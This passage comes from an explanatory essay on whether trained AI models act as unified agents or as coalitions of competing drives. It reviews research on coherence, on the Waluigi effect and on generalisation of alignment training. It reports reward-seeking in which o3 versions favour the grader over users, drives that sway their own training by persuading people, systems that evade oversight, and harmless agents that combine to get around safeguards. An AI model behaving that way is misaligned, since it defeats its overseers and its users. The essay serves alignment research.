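Both parts gain from the logarithmic pool. It makes each part's second choice less likely and its last choice more likely, but the higher chance of help, which both rank first, outweighs this. Both lose from the simple average, which amounts to picking one part at random to decide.

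Lee and colleagues prove that a simple average can never make some parts better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling can benefit every part, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With two, the pooled probability lies between the parts' lowest and highest probabilities, so if the parts disagree, at least one part's favourite outcome becomes less likely. Even with three or more outcomes, some sets of parts can't all gain, whatever their weights. And when a part that gains is itself made of smaller parts, one of those may lose.

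These results are about which coalitions are possible, and they don't help us find one. Lee and colleagues also prove that any set of probabilities can be split into as many different parts as we like, so being able to describe a model as a coalition is no evidence that it is one. Economists ran into the same problem when they allowed a person any number of selves. Treating probability as desire is also questionable, since a forecaster who expects rain doesn't necessarily want it.

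Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be friendly sometimes makes it easier for users to draw out a hostile character. The effect is named after the villainous double of the video game character Luigi. They prove that if training gives more weight to a friendly part, takes none from other parts that agree with it, and barely changes the model's overall behaviour, then an opposed part must also gain weight. The result depends mostly on the requirement that behaviour barely change, because something has to cancel the push toward friendliness. They describe the result as a theoretical baseline, and say that its "personas" need not match anything identifiable inside a real model.

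### Evidence from trained models

The clearest example of separate drives comes from a small network that navigates mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In 2023, Turner and colleagues reported that when they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending on the maze. They found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location, and could partly steer the network by altering them. This is good evidence of two goals that depend on context, but not of bargaining between them.

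Larger language models seem more unified, at least in what they say they prefer. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models gave fewer circular answers, and a single utility function predicted their choices better. They also came closer to valuing lotteries at their expected utility. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4o about delayed payments, its answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve. A model that acted on such answers over time could reverse its preferences, as people do. GPT-4o may have picked up the pattern from human writing.

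*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, seems to support the opposite conclusion. They asked models the same questions repeatedly and divided the models' errors into bias (the consistent part) and variance (the part that differs from one attempt to the next). They defined incoherence as variance's share of the total error. Models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but often equally or less coherent on the hardest ones.

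Incoherence in this sense can rise even as a model improves. If bias contributes 4 units of error and variance contributes 1, incoherence is 20 percent. If a larger model reduces bias to 1 and leaves variance unchanged, incoherence rises to 50 percent, although total error falls from 5 to 2. Scattered errors don't imply rival goals, since an archer with a shaky hand will scatter arrows around a single target. Rival goals would be more likely to produce distinct clusters of answers, each suited to a different goal. The two studies are compatible because a model can have orderly preferences about outcomes and still be erratic on difficult tasks.

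Researchers can also look for separate drives by training a model in one context and checking whether its behaviour changes in others. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic, Claude's developer, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts, as shard theory would predict.

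But some training does carry over. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Training models on cases resembling the test improved their scores on it, but not their results on separate audits. Training may therefore carry over more widely when a model learns reasons rather than a set of answers.

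OpenAI has also reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved behaviour on several other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models. GPT-OSS-20B improved in areas the training hadn't covered and better resisted prompts designed to give it a bad character. The effects in other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data wasn't good enough for them or because they had less room to improve.

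*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy experiment in which a small model chose its own rewards. Zhong ran the training 60 times, and no two runs ended up quite alike. One model wrote as a party loyalist, and another produced hyphenated nonsense. Most models were largely consistent from one question to the next, but this may not be evidence of a unified character, because repetition can look like consistency. Many of them, for instance, tended to answer "yes" to any question.

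### Varied training and reward-seeking

If training in one context creates a local drive, training in many contexts might create a general one. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical model of reinforcement learning. Suppose a system gets reward 1,000 times. If every reward is for the same task, a habit that suits the task gets plenty of reinforcement. If the rewards are spread over 1,000 tasks, each task's habit is reinforced once, while a strategy of working out what the grader wants could be reinforced every time. The less likely the system is to try that strategy at first, the more varied the training has to be for the strategy to take over.

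*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It also predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

Apollo and OpenAI had earlier found signs of this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and that another authority, such as its users, preferred something else. Versions from later in training followed the grader's preferences more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The tendency is therefore not inevitable, though this one exception doesn't show what prevents it.

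If van der Weij and colleagues are right, how unified a model is depends partly on how developers train it. Narrow training would leave a collection of habits, while broad training could produce something closer to a unified maximizer, possibly with a goal nobody intended.

### Where the analogy with people breaks down

Developers usually train a network by measuring its error as one number, called the loss, and adjusting every connection slightly to reduce it. No part of the network has a loss of its own, whereas each network in the simulated animals learned from a separate reward.

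A single loss doesn't guarantee a single goal, though. In the maze network's training, heading for the cheese and heading for the corner almost always led the same way, so training didn't force the network to learn only one of these goals. Natural selection also favors a single outcome, reproductive success, and still produced hunger, fear and many other drives. Training should remove a conflict between drives only when the conflict arises during training and increases the loss.

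Networks have no counterpart to intragenomic conflict. A developer who copies a network copies every connection in it, so no part can spread by harming the rest.

Ainslie's account of how interests arise carries over better, because it requires only that different behaviours earn reward at different times. *Puria's Shortform* (2026) describes a similar process in AI training, in which a motivation that leads to highly rewarded behaviour grows at the expense of others the model might have acted on in the same context. But an interest that lasts has usually learned to obstruct its competitors, and it is unclear how a drive in a network could do that if it has no control over how training changes it. Ngo replies that a capable model might influence its own training by helping to select the data, choosing what to explore, or persuading people to change the procedure. This is conceivable, but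 it requires a drive that understands the training process and can act on that understanding.

Bargaining over time would work differently too, because in Ainslie's account it depends on remembering past lapses. Many AI systems begin each conversation with no memory of the last, so a lapse in one can't discourage them in another. But thousands of copies of a model may face similar choices at the same moment, and if one keeps a promise, that is strong evidence that the others will. Jørgensen and colleagues note that agents that deal with their own copies, or can inspect one another's internal settings, may call for a different standard of rationality. They show that whether a group counts as one agent can depend on which standard is used.

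Outsiders would also have unusual influence over a contract between subagents. Developers could in principle enforce it, for instance by restoring an earlier version of the model after a breach. The next round of training could also accidentally destroy the contract, since it may strengthen one subagent and weaken the other.

### What a coalition would mean for safety

A divided system might be safer because developers would not have to get everything right. If training instilled a real concern for people alongside several other drives, that concern could keep some influence as the system grew more capable. If each drive had a veto, it could block a disastrous plan that every other drive favoured. Ngo suggests that such a system might itself resist becoming a single-minded maximizer, because most of its current goals would lose out.

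Ngo also thinks oversight could help even if the system as a whole could evade it. A drive that sided with people could warn them about the others, and that possibility would strengthen its position in any internal bargain even if it never gave a warning. Developers could then improve the system's behaviour by making it easy to report problems, without knowing exactly which drives it has.

An AI with a partly right set of drives may still produce a terrible result. The forum writer So8res considers a proposal to train an AI to care about diamonds. He expects that even if some concern for diamonds survived training, the AI would best satisfy all its drives by filling the universe with something other than diamond. Similarly, if concern for people were only one term in a weighted sum, the other terms could outweigh it.

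A coalition would also be harder to test. Its behaviour might change when a new option altered the internal bargain, or when an unfamiliar situation activated a drive that no test had triggered. Checking the parts separately wouldn't be enough, because a whole can pursue something that none of its parts does, as the actor and critic do together. Jørgensen and colleagues worry about the same problem among separate AI systems, where several agents, each harmless alone, might combine their abilities to get around safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.
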